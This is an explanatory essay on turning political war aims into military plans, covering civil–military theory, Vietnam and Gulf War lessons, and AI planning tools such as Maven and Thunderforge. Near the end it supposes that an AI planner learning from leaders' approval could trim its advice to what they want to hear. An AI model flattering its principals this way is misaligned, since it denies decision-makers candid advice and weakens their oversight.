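# Political Aims, Civil–Military Dialogue and Uncertain Objectives in AI War Planning

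## What an AI war planner needs to be told

War planning turns what a government wants from a war into instructions its armed forces can carry out. Staff officers in large headquarters do most of it, and software does a growing share. An AI planner is an AI system that drafts, compares or revises military plans for a campaign or a whole war. It works for one or more principals, the people or bodies whose aims it should serve, such as a president or a cabinet. To rank plans, it needs some account of what its principals want, and governments often find that hard to give.

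### Aims, objectives and tasks

Suppose a country loses an island to a neighbor's surprise landing. Its political aim, or war aim, is what the government wants the war to achieve, perhaps restoring its administration of the island with the islanders safe. A military objective is a result that the armed forces can bring about themselves and that should serve the aim, such as defeating the neighbor's garrison on the island. Tasks are the pieces of work needed to achieve the objective, such as using submarines to stop the supply ships and landing a brigade on the north beach to take the airfield.

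The forces can complete every task and reach the objective while the government still misses its aim. For example, the brigade may take the airfield and the garrison may surrender, but the neighbor may go on shelling the harbor from the mainland so that nobody can live there. The government may also achieve its aim without anyone defeating the garrison, if the neighbor leaves after two months of blockade and a face-saving treaty.

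"Get the island back" also leaves much unspecified. The government might want to make sure the neighbor never tries again, which would favor sinking the neighbor's fleet in port, or it might care most about keeping a nervous ally on its side, which would be a reason not to. Planners try to settle such questions by writing an end state, the conditions that must hold when the operation is over (no hostile troops on the island, the ferry running). An end state is more exact than an aim, but it can specify conditions that don't match what the government wants.

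### How the United States makes a plan

On paper, American war planning runs from the top down. The president and the secretary of defense, whose department now uses the name Department of War, give guidance to a combatant commander, the officer in charge of American forces in a region. Central Command, for example, covers the Middle East and fought the 2026 war with Iran. The guidance describes the situation to plan for, the outcome the leaders want, and the limits: which forces are available, which borders nobody may cross, and how much risk is tolerable.

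The commander's staff then begins planning. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a South Korean proposal for automating this work, divides it into analysing the mission, developing courses of action, analysing them, and making a decision. In mission analysis, the staff reads the guidance and works out which tasks it implies, what constraints apply and what assumptions are needed. A course of action is one broad way of doing the job, with the main forces, places and timing. For the island, the staff might offer three: blockade and wait, land at once, or strike the fleet first and land afterwards. Officers play out each one against the enemy's likely responses and estimate losses, time and risk. They compare the results against a list of criteria. The commander then picks a course of action and takes it to the civilian leaders,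 who can approve it, change it or send it back. Planners wait until after that to write the detailed plan, with named units, shipping schedules, fuel and rules of engagement.

None of this binds a commander absolutely. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library*, the public collection of American joint doctrine, describes doctrine as official advice and the commander's judgment as paramount.

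Staff officers use the political aim mainly at two points in their work. In mission analysis, they restate it in their own words. Later, they choose the criteria for comparing options and weight each one, which in effect sets how many weeks of delay count as much as one lost ship. A leader may never see those weights. An AI planner needs both the aim and the weights in a form it can calculate with.

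### What the tools do in late 2026

Some military AI tools only describe the situation, by merging sensor feeds and putting them on a map, while others suggest what to do. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, treats this as the distinction that matters, because a tool that proposes courses of action changes which choices a commander sees. He classes two of the best-known American systems, Maven Smart System and Thunderforge, as tools that propose courses of action.

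Maven began in 2017 as a project to spot objects in drone video. It is now a command and targeting platform built by the software company Palantir. In May 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief told Congress that Maven had more than 50,000 users, with access from front-line operators to the president (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). By September it had more than 100,000, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

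Maven's largest test was the war with Iran, which began at the end of February 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was more than double the tempo of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The number of strikes reached 13,000 over 38 days. Stanley credited the system with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds", though this is the department's account of its own program.

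In late November, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that the war had no end in sight almost nine months after the first strikes. Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official whom O'Connor interviewed, said that the military uses these AI systems mainly to produce as many valuable targets as possible. The systems do not address whether more and faster strikes bring strategic success, and Feldstein thinks leaders confused the two. In the terms of the island example, the software was working on tasks and perhaps on objectives, but not on the aim, which shifted more than once during the war.

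Thunderforge is closer to actual planning. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave Scale AI a prototype contract to build it, with software from Anduril and a language model from Microsoft (DefenseScoop, 2025). The first customers were Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. Its stated uses go well beyond picking targets and include campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment (Defense One, 2025). AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of steps on their own, run simulated wargames and refine the proposed courses of action. The system is also meant to draft operation plans and orders. Indo-Pacific Command was due to try it that summer in Pacific Sentry, its annual headquarters exercise, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025).

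It is harder to say how well it works. According to an item about a Scale AI eBook for senior commanders, relayed in *Media Monitor* (2026), planning teams finished mission analysis 36 percent faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. The item credits the test to an unnamed research organization, but the company selling the system is promoting the result, so it is best read as a vendor's claim. Even if the 36 percent figure is accurate, it measures how fast a staff gets through its guidance, not whether the staff understands it correctly.

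Newer tools come closer to agents that propose options with little or no prompting. One is meant to give commanders new target options "within seconds" (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*). In his testimony, Stanley mentions an "Agent Network" project and a decision tool for supply and its risks, both with Indo-Pacific Command. He also says the department's general AI platform has more than 60,000 agents, but his examples are agents that look up statutes or answer questions about the law of armed conflict, which is far from war planning. The department set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects, but Kane and Chaudhry say that it missed the date and has not commented on where the projects stand. Park and colleagues say more generally that secrecy prevents outsiders from judging how mature any of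 these planning systems are.

On the public record, people still decide whether to fight, what for and within what limits, and commanders still choose among the options. Critics and others disagree about how much of a choice that is at such speed. At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that targeting may move faster than the people who are supposed to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Kane and Chaudhry point to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's recommendation too readily, which a fluent answer with exact coordinates is likely to make worse.

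### Cheap prediction and the value of judgment

The best-known argument about what AI leaves for people to do in war comes from the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay. Their *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) splits a decision into four parts: data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means using the information one has to fill in what is missing, so it includes recognizing a tank in a photograph as well as estimating when a convoy will arrive. Judgment means specifying payoffs, or how good or bad each outcome would be. They argue that predictions are useless until someone has decided what matters, so machine learning, by making prediction easier, raises the demand for judgment, much as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter.

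An AI planner depends on people settling the payoffs in advance, which is sometimes possible. If they can define precisely which conditions call for which action, the machine can apply that one judgment to thousands of cases. Goldfarb and Lindsay give a medical example. Some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, so a developer could write the rule once. For others, such as diabetes or depression, the treatment depends on the patient, so a doctor has to judge each time. They sort military work in the same way, by how clear the goals are and how good the data are.

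| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (a weapon fires on the wrong target) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

Defining the mission sits in the bottom right. Goldfarb and Lindsay call it the consummate act of judgment, since it fixes both what the force should achieve and what it must not do, and they think AI is of little help with it. In *Prediction and Judgment*, their longer treatment, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) add that AI prediction needs good data and clear judgment, and that war often provides neither. They also expect a clever enemy to respond by changing the problem, so wars fought with AI may drag on without a result. The Iran war looks much like that, but wars dragged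 on long before language models existed, and one case cannot show that AI was the reason.

In 2020, before the language models that arrived from late 2022 onward, Goldfarb and Lindsay could reasonably treat AI as a set of prediction machines, good at classifying and forecasting. Today's models draft orders, and Park and colleagues note that researchers have had them play opposing national leaders in simulated crises. Models can now do some of the work of planning. A capable model can also at least attempt much of what Goldfarb and Lindsay counted as judgment, such as noticing that the mission has changed and the old data no longer apply. The comparison with bread and butter holds only if machines supply prediction but not judgment. If models supply passable judgment at low cost, the value of ordinary staff judgment could fall.

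Some specialists still separate prediction from judgment, as Goldfarb and Lindsay did. Brenner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasting but says nobody can rely on it for judgment. In a shorter version of the argument, Brenner adds that the more consequential a decision is, the less people will want machines alone to make it. That claim is about authority, so better models do not refute it.

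They also don't affect the part of Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument that matters most for war aims, which is that somebody has to supply the payoffs. A model might correctly forecast that a president would give up the island's fishing grounds for a quick ceasefire. That forecast is correct because of the president's preference, however the model rates the bargain. So greater capability turns some of what used to be judgment into a new problem of predicting what this government would choose if it saw the options. There is little data for such predictions, because few leaders fight more than one or two wars.

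### A fixed goal or an uncertain one

An engineer could build an AI planner in two ways. In the first, officials settle the goal before planning starts, and engineers write it as a scoring rule that adds points for recovering the island and subtracts points for each ship lost, civilian killed and week of fighting. The planner looks for the plan with the highest expected score. It can account for uncertainty about the weather, the enemy's reserves or the ally's resolve, but it treats the scoring rule as certain. Officials can replace the rule whenever they like, but until they do, the planner doesn't treat anything they say or choose as evidence that the rule is wrong.

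The second design works under objective uncertainty, in which the planner assigns probabilities to several possible aims instead of assuming one fixed aim. It might start with a 60 percent probability that the government mainly wants the island back with little loss, 30 percent that it wants the neighbor's navy out of action for a generation, and 10 percent that the ally comes first. The planner updates these probabilities based on what leaders say and which options they approve or reject. It can ask them a question when the answer might change the plan. It also practices deference, which means submitting the plan to a principal who can stop it and accepting the decision. The usual mathematical model for such a machine is the assistance game, in which the machine serves a human goal it does not know and must learn.

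Both planners could use the same forecasts and wargames, and both could recommend striking the fleet in port. Suppose the president sees the expected losses and refuses. The first planner removes that option and recommends the remaining plan that scores highest under the same rule. The second also removes it, but treats the refusal as evidence of what the president wants, so it may rerank all the other options, including ones the president hasn't seen.

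## Two models of how war aims are set: objective control and unequal dialogue

When a president rejects a plan, a general has to decide what the refusal means. The general can treat the aim as settled and look for another way to reach it, or go back and find out what the president wants to achieve. Scholars of civil–military relations have debated since the 1950s which a good officer should do. The underlying problem, as the political scientist Peter Feaver described it in *The Civil-military Problematique* (1996), is that a country wants armed forces strong enough to do anything civilians ask but subordinate enough to do only what civilians authorize.

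### Huntington's bargain

Most American officers learn about objective control early in their careers. The political scientist Samuel Huntington set out this model in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Under this model, civilians decide whether to fight and what for, while officers, as experts in what he called the "management of violence", plan and run the operations. Classics of Strategy's *Book: The Soldier and the State* describes this as a bargain in which civilians leave officers alone in their own field, and officers stay out of politics and serve whichever civilians legitimately hold power.

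Huntington argued that autonomy leads to obedience, because officers who can concentrate on their own craft become professionals, and professionals are politically neutral and do as the government tells them. He concluded that a country could have both strong forces and firm civilian control. He contrasted this with subjective control, in which civilians intervene in military matters and officers defer to them on how to fight. He expected armies run that way to fail in battle.

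In this model, leaders first set the aims and officers then respond with options, an exchange that the political scientist Risa Brooks calls transactional in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020). Huntington also wanted officers to keep politics out of their analysis. A staff planning to retake the island would work out how to land the brigade and leave concerns about the nervous ally to the cabinet.

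Admirers of objective control often cite the 1991 Gulf War. The administration of George H. W. Bush let General Norman Schwarzkopf run the campaign almost entirely as he saw fit, and the ground fighting lasted a hundred hours. However, *Mending the Broken Dialogue* (2016), a Council on Foreign Relations study by Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes, recounts that Schwarzkopf went into the ceasefire talks without clear guidance from the White House or instructions from the State Department, and that no senior civilian attended. He agreed that Iraq's army could keep flying helicopters, which helped it kill thousands of Shia and Kurdish rebels. Without civilian direction, a general had decided the political question of how much force to leave in the Iraqi government's hands.

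### Clausewitz, Cohen and the right to probe

An older view comes from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832. He treated war as politics carried on with other means. The political aim comes first, he wrote, but it has to adapt to the means available and may change radically as it does. His rule for the extreme case, quoted in NDU Press (2025), is that once the effort exceeds the value of the political object, the government must give up the object and make peace. The aim therefore includes a limit on what the government will sacrifice for it. A government that would lose 200 soldiers for the island but not 5,000 can't fully say what it wants until somebody estimates the losses. Clausewitz also thought that purely military advice was impossible, as Edinburgh University Press' *Clausewitz and Civil–Military Relations* (2019) points out, which directly contradicts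 Huntington.

Eliot Cohen, a professor of strategic studies, built on Clausewitz in *Supreme Command* (2002), where he called Huntington's model the "normal" theory and contrasted it with the conduct of four wartime leaders. Abraham Lincoln's commander, George McClellan, was so reluctant to attack that Lincoln said he would like to borrow the army if McClellan did not want to use it (repeated in David, *A Quintessential Factor in Strategy Formulation*, 2023). Lincoln kept looking until he found Ulysses Grant, whose idea of the war matched his own. Georges Clemenceau, who became French premier in 1917, had to balance two able generals, Ferdinand Foch, who leaned toward attack, and Philippe Pétain, who leaned toward defense. David Ben-Gurion forced commanders who knew insurgency to build a conventional army during the Arab–Israeli war of 1948.

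Winston Churchill questioned his military chiefs about nearly everything. He ordered them to avoid killing French civilians in bombing raids, because the deaths would strain a fragile alliance. He also held back the metal chaff that would have hidden British bombers from German radar, so that Germany would not learn the technique. In another of Cohen's examples, Churchill oversaw a decision about whether to make Atlantic convoys two knots faster. Ships in a faster convoy were safer, but slower ships could not join it and ran a greater risk. A naval staff could have made this decision by itself, but Britain's survival depended on the cargoes, so it was also a decision about which risks the country would accept. In an AI planner, the same choice would be expressed as a number in the scoring rule.

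Cohen called this way of working an unequal dialogue. Political and military leaders spoke bluntly to each other throughout the war, whereas the normal theory confines their conversation to its beginning and end. The politicians clearly had the final say. But according to *Supreme Command*, a later reassessment of the book in the Claremont Review of Books, none of the four simply dictated to subordinates, and all of them tolerated and promoted people who disagreed with them. Cohen thought politicians should be free to question any military matter, or as Churchill put it, "It is always right to probe." He did not want them to run battles, and thought those who tried were almost always foolish.

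Cohen's reading of Vietnam follows from this. He thinks President Lyndon Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, looked at the wrong details. They picked bombing targets themselves but never tested whether the army's strategy of wearing the enemy down was working. Many officers, though, remember the war as proof that civilians should keep out of military decisions.

### Officers want an end state and presidents want a price

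In 2015 the director of the Joint Staff, which supports the Joint Chiefs, described the military's frustration to a group of defense fellows: "We want objectives, they want options." Alice Hunt Friend and Mara Karlin report the remark in *Towards a Concept of Good Civilian Guidance*, published in War on the Rocks, and argue that civilian guidance and military advice depend on each other and that neither can come first. Davidson and her co-authors call this a chicken-and-egg dilemma.

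In the island example, the neighbor lands, and the president asks the regional commander what the armed forces can do. The commander's staff asks what end state to plan for, because the end state determines which units, ships and supplies a plan needs. The president doesn't know yet. The choice between insisting on the whole island, accepting a ceasefire and going after the neighbor's fleet depends on how many lives would be lost, how much money each option would cost and which forces it would take from elsewhere. The commander's staff can work that out, but they are waiting for the president to choose an end state.

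The president can ask for a guess at what an aim would require before choosing it, or choose an aim without knowing. Officers guess cautiously, and one former State Department official complained that the military offers two options, "nonintervention or World War III". If the president chooses the aim first, the staff spends weeks on it, checking that units are ready and can reach the area with fuel and food. That usually leaves time to develop one course of action fully, along with a larger and a smaller version. Planners hardly look at other end states, so the president never learns what a different aim would have required.

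Something similar happened with Afghanistan in 2009. President Barack Obama's main goal was to stop terrorists from attacking the United States. The military proposed sending 20,000, 40,000 or 85,000 more troops. The largest number was politically impossible, and the uniformed leaders immediately supported 40,000. Obama told the joint chiefs that he had "one option that was framed as three options". He approved 30,000 and spent a day dictating a five-page order. Presidents almost never give orders in such detail.

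This circle continued for two years over Syria. Crisis planning began in March 2011, but the White House never formally said it intended to intervene. It kept asking for new options as Syria fragmented and the old ones went out of date. In the twenty-fifth month, General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, published a short letter to a senator with five options, each with its own end state, costs and risks. All were expensive, and none looked likely to settle the war. Davidson and colleagues think this disappointing letter was what many civilians had been waiting for.

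They propose to make such a letter routine by adding a new stage before detailed planning. Civilians and officers would together sketch several options that differ in outcome, method or both. For each option, they would state the problem it addresses, what the forces would do, what they would need, what other missions would lose, what could go wrong, and how soon the president must decide. The figures would be rough, about as detailed as those in the least detailed of the Pentagon's four levels of plan. Detailed planning would start once the president had seen the trade-offs.

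The evidence for the diagnosis is good for qualitative research. It comes from about a dozen long interviews with retired senior leaders, focus groups of planners, and a workshop, and both civilians and officers describe the same disagreement. The proposed remedy is less certain to help. Officers distrust quick options because nobody has checked that they would work, and a president who chooses an unworkable option is worse off than one who waits.

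Jim Golby, an Army strategist who has advised a vice president and a chairman of the Joint Chiefs, goes further in *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* (The Strategy Bridge, 2017). He tells officers to assume that leaders will settle on an end state only at the end of the decision process and will keep revising it afterward. Staffs should start parallel plans for several end states and meanwhile ask civilians which problems they might want solved. Their advice also has to change during the war, because leaders may come to want something different as losses mount, the enemy adapts or an ally wavers, and a memo written in the first week can't allow for all of these changes. Golby still wants officers to offer unpopular advice. When leaders ask for an option that officers consider unwise, he wants the officers to develop it and be frank about its drawbacks.

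### How the models hold up

The four leaders Cohen studies all won their wars, so his cases can show that questioning generals closely is compatible with victory, but not that it helps. Showing that it helps would also require studying leaders who questioned their generals closely and lost, and leaders who kept their distance and won.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq is an awkward case for Cohen. President George W. Bush had *Supreme Command* on his vacation reading list the summer before. His defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, negotiated constantly with the commander, General Tommy Franks, and cut the planned force from 385,000 troops to 145,000, with another 130,000 in reserve. Rumsfeld had political as well as military reasons. A smaller force could deploy without committing the United States to war, and would put less strain on Kuwait, the only country it could invade from. But planning for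 the occupation was thin. Work on governing Iraq after the war began only at the start of 2003, with an untrained staff of fewer than a hundred.

In September 2003 Cohen judged that the planning for the Iraq war had followed the unequal dialogue and that Rumsfeld had won his war, at least on the battlefield. By 2005 Iraq had deteriorated badly, and Cohen said he had not known how incompetent the government would be at the task that followed the fighting. Davidson and colleagues describe the same planning as a one-sided, dysfunctional conversation. Brooks, in *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy*, calls it a breakdown in communication, and cites Britain under David Lloyd George in the First World War as a case where friction turned into rivalry.

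If observers decide what counts as an unequal dialogue only after they know how the war went, the theory can never be proved wrong. One way to avoid this is to look at how dissenters are treated before the war starts. Shortly before the invasion of Iraq, the Army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, said publicly that stabilizing the country would take several hundred thousand troops. Rumsfeld repudiated the estimate, and the other chiefs sidelined Shinseki. Judged by this treatment, the planning for Iraq did not qualify as an unequal dialogue, although the man who devised the model thought at the time that it did.

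Huntington wrongly predicted that a liberal America could not keep up the forces it needed for the Cold War unless its values turned conservative. As Classics of Strategy recounts, Feaver pointed out that the United States prevailed while its society almost certainly became more individualistic, and that civilians intruded on military matters throughout. Brooks also argues that under Huntington's model, in which civilians choose the ends and officers choose the means, nobody is responsible for asking whether the means will achieve the ends. Small Wars Journal's *It's Time to Ditch Huntington* (2025) links his influence to America's failures in counterinsurgency, but that link is hard to establish because civilians interfered a good deal in those wars too.

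Huntington's defenders can fairly reply that he never asked for unlimited autonomy and left policy and grand strategy to civilians. On that reading, the White House violated his division of labor in 1991, when it let a general negotiate without instructions, and Rumsfeld violated it again when he overrode professionals on the size of the force. Feaver himself credits Huntington with building on democratic theory when his critics did not. Constant dialogue also has drawbacks that tend not to show in Cohen's cases. On the day the 2011 air campaign in Libya began, White House officials quizzed Defense Secretary Robert Gates about the targeting of Libyan ground forces. He retorted that they couldn't "use a screwdriver reaching from D.C. to Libya". Close contact can also turn officers into courtiers, which Huntington wanted a politically neutral officer corps to prevent. In 1965, none of the joint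 chiefs corrected Johnson when he told them they were all "Johnson men".

The reply is weaker on the circular problem. Civilians are supposed to set a clear aim at the start, but they cannot do so if they need the officers' estimates to form one.

Both models also rely on officers who advise candidly and then carry out the decision. Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) tries to explain this behavior rather than assume it. It uses principal-agent theory, a branch of economics that studies what happens when someone hires an expert who knows more than they do and may want something different. Civilians are the principals and officers are the agents. Officers "work" when they do what civilians want and "shirk" when they don't, so an energetic general who pushes his own favorite policy is shirking in Feaver's sense.

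A stripped-down version of the argument fits in one line. Suppose an officer dislikes the president's choice and could quietly stall it. Stalling is worth *b* to the officer. The president's staff will catch it with probability *p*, and being caught costs the officer *c*, perhaps a promotion. The officer stalls if

*b* > *p* × *c*

If *b* is 2 and *c* is 10, the staff has to catch more than one case in five to make stalling not worthwhile. Leaders can raise *p* by watching more closely, but Friend and Karlin note, following Feaver, that close monitoring also strains trust. How closely to watch therefore depends on how far apart the two sides' wishes are, which varies with the president and the general.

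Golby gives some everyday examples. A general at the Pentagon, asked how the services could cut their budgets by ten percent, told a colleague that they could do it but wouldn't say so, in case somebody then made the cuts. President Bill Clinton believed that General Colin Powell's options for Bosnia contained inflated costs and troop numbers. After Clinton carefully chose Powell's successor, the options he received changed significantly. Officers also exploit disagreements between Congress and the president. A president can't easily tell a padded estimate from an honest warning, and Rumsfeld dismissed a warning that he should have taken seriously.

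### From officers to machines

Objective control resembles an AI planner with a fixed scoring rule, and unequal dialogue resembles one that is uncertain about its objective. The second planner handles the circular problem better because it can start work before anyone has named an end state. It would produce plans close to Golby's parallel plans and attach a probability to each end state.

Neither match is exact. Huntington's officer can notice that an order no longer makes sense and ask about it, whereas a planner that treats its rule as certain has no reason to ask. Some officers do see themselves in a way close to the fixed rule. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded in Afghanistan in 2009, said ten years later that the war was the civilians' responsibility and that he, as a "technician", had needed the extra troops to meet his operational objectives. Brooks finds this narrow view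 of his role striking.

In Cohen's unequal dialogue, leaders ask most of the questions, and they ask about the officers' assumptions. A planner with objective uncertainty instead asks the leader about preferences. A president would need to do more than answer those questions. Like Churchill, the president would also need to cross-examine the planner, asking why a landing takes two brigades and what happens if the airfield is mined. Clemenceau had the further advantage of two generals who disagreed, whereas two copies of the same model might give the same advice.

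An officer also has a career, which leaders can advance or ruin, and the *c* in Feaver's bet depends on it. Developers can retrain or replace a planner, but that is more like repairing it than punishing it, so monitoring would have to catch faults directly instead of deterring them. A planner with no promotion to protect may be franker in some ways. But Brooks warns of officers who guess what leaders want to hear and trim their advice to fit, and a planner that learns from leaders' approval could pick up the same habit.

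American officers also swear an oath to the Constitution, not to the president, so their duty can conflict with what the president wants. NDU Press (2017) describes the commission and oath as an individual moral commitment and the foundation of the public's trust in the armed forces. Conscience can lead an officer to refuse an order, resign or, like Shinseki, give an unwelcome estimate in public. Engineers can build refusals into an AI planner, but then they, or whoever instructs them, have made the moral choice in advance.

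## The post-Vietnam demand for clear objectives

Many of the Americans who commanded in Vietnam had never been sure what the war was for. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, sent a 60-item survey to 173 Army generals who had commanded there between 1965 and 1972, according to War Room, the Army War College's online journal. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes the finding from his 1977 book that almost 70 percent of the generals who managed the war were uncertain of its objectives. They were answering in hindsight, about a war that had gone badly. Their experience is still the basis of the best argument for settling aims before any person or machine starts to plan, although an officer who won't plan until the president names an aim can look obstructive.

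### What Summers took from Vietnam

Harry Summers, an infantry colonel who fought in Korea and Vietnam, wrote *On Strategy* (Summers, 1982), the Army's most influential account of what went wrong in the Vietnam War. It opens with a conversation he had in Hanoi in April 1975. When he told a North Vietnamese colonel that his side had never beaten the Americans on the battlefield, the colonel replied that this might be so, but it was "also irrelevant".

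Summers thought the Army had done its tasks superbly. At its height it moved almost a million soldiers a year in and out of Vietnam, and it threw back the enemy in one engagement after another. He blamed the defeat on a missing link between military means and political aims. Political scientists had explained why the United States should fight, and systems analysts had worked out what to fight with. But officers had drifted into helping the analysts with budgets and equipment instead of working out how those means would bring about the political result.

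A year later, in *Lessons*, Summers (1983) put more of the blame on the White House. He argued that President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers used bombing to send signals and always tried to keep their options open. Sorties against the North rose from 55,000 in 1965 to 148,000 in 1966, when the United States was spending $9.60 for every dollar of damage it did. In July 1965 Johnson approved more than 200,000 troops without any assurance that they would be enough to prop up the government in Saigon. When Clark Clifford, the new defense secretary, asked for the plan to win in 1968, nobody could show him one or tell him how long winning would take or how many more men it would need. Summers wanted the president and Congress to define a war's aims together, and he wanted Congress to declare war before large forces went into sustained combat.

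He also repeated an Army joke in which Pentagon officials in 1969 feed a computer the population, output and troop numbers of both countries and ask when the United States will win. The computer answers, "You won in 1964!" The officials had left out what each side wanted and how much it was willing to sacrifice.

Milan Vego of the Naval War College disagrees, arguing in *Determining Political Objectives* (2025) that the aims were clear at the start. He quotes Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who in March 1964 called for "an independent non-communist South Vietnam". Vego and the generals could both be right. McNamara's phrase describes a result, but generals also needed to know how many lives it was worth, whether to invade the North, and what to do if Saigon could not govern before they could plan for it.

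### Weinberger's six tests

The next dispute over aims began in Lebanon in 1982, when President Ronald Reagan sent 1,200 marines to Beirut airport as peacekeepers against the advice of his defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Weinberger and the chiefs complained that the marines had no defined objective beyond being there. In October 1983 a truck bomb killed 241 Americans in their barracks (*The Weinberger Doctrine*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2014).

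A year later Weinberger proposed six tests for sending American forces into combat abroad. Weinberger (1984), in *The Uses of Military Power*, gives them in this order:

| Test | Bearing on the aim |
|---|---|
| The interest at stake is vital to the country or its allies | How much the aim is worth |
| The country commits enough force to win, or none | Assumes that leaders know what winning means |
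| Political and military objectives are clear, and leaders know how the forces will achieve them | States the aim and ties the tasks to it |
| Leaders keep reassessing the fit between objectives and forces | Lets the aim change |
| The public and Congress will probably support the commitment | Who has to accept the aim |
| Force is the last resort | Whether other means could achieve it |

People who cite Weinberger's tests often overlook the one about reassessment, which says that "conditions and objectives invariably change during the course of a conflict" and that forces must change with them. He opposed starting without an aim and then sending in troops a few at a time while leaders looked for one, but he was not asking for the equivalent of a fixed scoring rule.

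The tests are also looser than they sound. J. William Fulbright, who had chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee during Vietnam, and Seth Tillman thought them so broad and subjective that they would hardly have kept the country out of that war. McNamara's phrase would probably have passed them. In *The Recourse to War* (Sabrosky and Sloane, 1989), an appraisal published by the Army War College, Samuel Newland and Douglas Johnson conclude that on the military side the tests tended to create as many problems as they were meant to solve. One reason is that planners still had to interpret them.

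Colin Powell had been Weinberger's military assistant and read the speech in draft. By 1991 he was chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and journalists were starting to attach his name to the tests. He added little to them. He emphasized "decisive military means", which reporters called invincible force, and what leaders owe the people they send to fight. In 1992 he wrote that their lives should not be "squandered for unclear purposes". The strategist Edward Luttwak called Powell's version an extreme case of bureaucratic self-protection.

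### Shultz's objection

Diplomats have traditionally been slower than defense officials to favor force, but Sabrosky and Sloane note that the two departments switched positions in this dispute. Secretary of State George Shultz had made his case seven months before Weinberger's speech, in *Power and Diplomacy in the 1980s* (Shultz, 1984). There he accepts as "undeniably true" that the country should not fight without a clear mission, public backing and enough resources. He also told senators that he agreed with Weinberger that force should be a last resort, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shultz Tells Senate Panel U.S. Must Be Willing to Use Force*.

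But Shultz expected most conflicts to fall between peace and all-out war, where a government might need a little force for a limited purpose, often to give its negotiators leverage. He thought Lebanon proved his point. The Syrians could tell from the argument in Washington that the Americans would not stay long, so Syria had no reason to compromise. In his memoirs, Shultz called Weinberger's tests "a complete abdication of the duties of leadership".

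In the island example, the president might want to blockade the garrison for two weeks to bring the neighbor to talks before deciding whether to fight for the whole island. On a strict reading of the tests, the ships would have to wait until the cabinet had settled its final aim and found the forces to achieve it, and by then the neighbor might have dug in.

Past interventions offer some support for both men's views. Vietnam is the usual example of using force as a signal, and it failed there. In Somalia in 1993, a relief mission turned into a peacekeeping mission with vague aims, and 18 American soldiers died in a raid on a warlord. In 1995, however, American officials told the New York Times that the aim of air strikes near Sarajevo was to "drop a few bombs and see what happens". The peace talks that ended the Bosnian war opened that November, though Croatian and Bosnian ground offensives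 had helped bring them about.

### Kuwait in 1991

Supporters of clear aims usually point to the Gulf War. Air & Space Forces Magazine, which had championed Weinberger's doctrine for years, judges that the war fully met his conditions. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney asked Powell for military options, and Powell insisted on hearing the political aims first. Vego thinks he was right. The aims that followed were limited to restoring Kuwait's territory and sovereignty. Vego adds that a wider aim would have shifted the regional balance of power toward Iran, which the United States did not want. With these limited aims, commanders could work out how much force they needed and when to stop.

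In his address of August 8, 1990, President George H. W. Bush listed a broader aim alongside Iraq's withdrawal, the security and stability of the Persian Gulf, but gave no way of telling when the region would be secure. The aims also left open whether Saddam Hussein should stay in power, how much of his army should survive, and what the United States would do if Iraqis rebelled. General Norman Schwarzkopf unintentionally settled part of this when he agreed at the ceasefire talks to let Iraq fly helicopters. In December 1998 American forces carried out 650 air sorties and 400 cruise missile strikes against Iraq in 70 hours. In 2003 they invaded to overthrow Saddam's government, which the first war had left in place.

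Bush's aims were clear partly because they covered so little. An AI planner that scored only Kuwait's freedom and American losses would have given no weight to the Iraqi helicopters. One that gave even a 20 percent probability to Bush caring what happened to the rebels would have had a reason to raise the issue of the helicopters before Schwarzkopf sat down with the Iraqis. Bush's defenders can fairly say that stopping at Kuwait looks wise after what happened in 2003, and that no government can settle a region's future before a four-day ground war.

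### Planning backward from the end

American joint planners still work much as Powell wanted. They write an end state and then work backward to the objectives and tasks that would produce it. Joint doctrine has also called for termination criteria, which are the standards an operation must meet before it can end. The president or the secretary of defense approves them. For the island, the criteria might require that the last enemy soldier has left, the ferry has run safely for 30 days, and the neighbor has signed a ceasefire. Criteria like these would have covered some of what the 1991 aims missed, but only if somebody had thought of the helicopters in advance.

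Vego's article is a recent defense of the same approach. He wants leaders to list possible aims, compare them with the country's interests, and choose and rank a few. They then roughly balance ends, ways and means, and announce the aims briefly and plainly. He says officers can't offer workable options without clear aims, but he also wants senior officers to help choose the aims, and leaders to change or abandon them when conditions change drastically. The balancing step brings back the circular problem, because leaders need to know which options are workable before they can balance aims with means.

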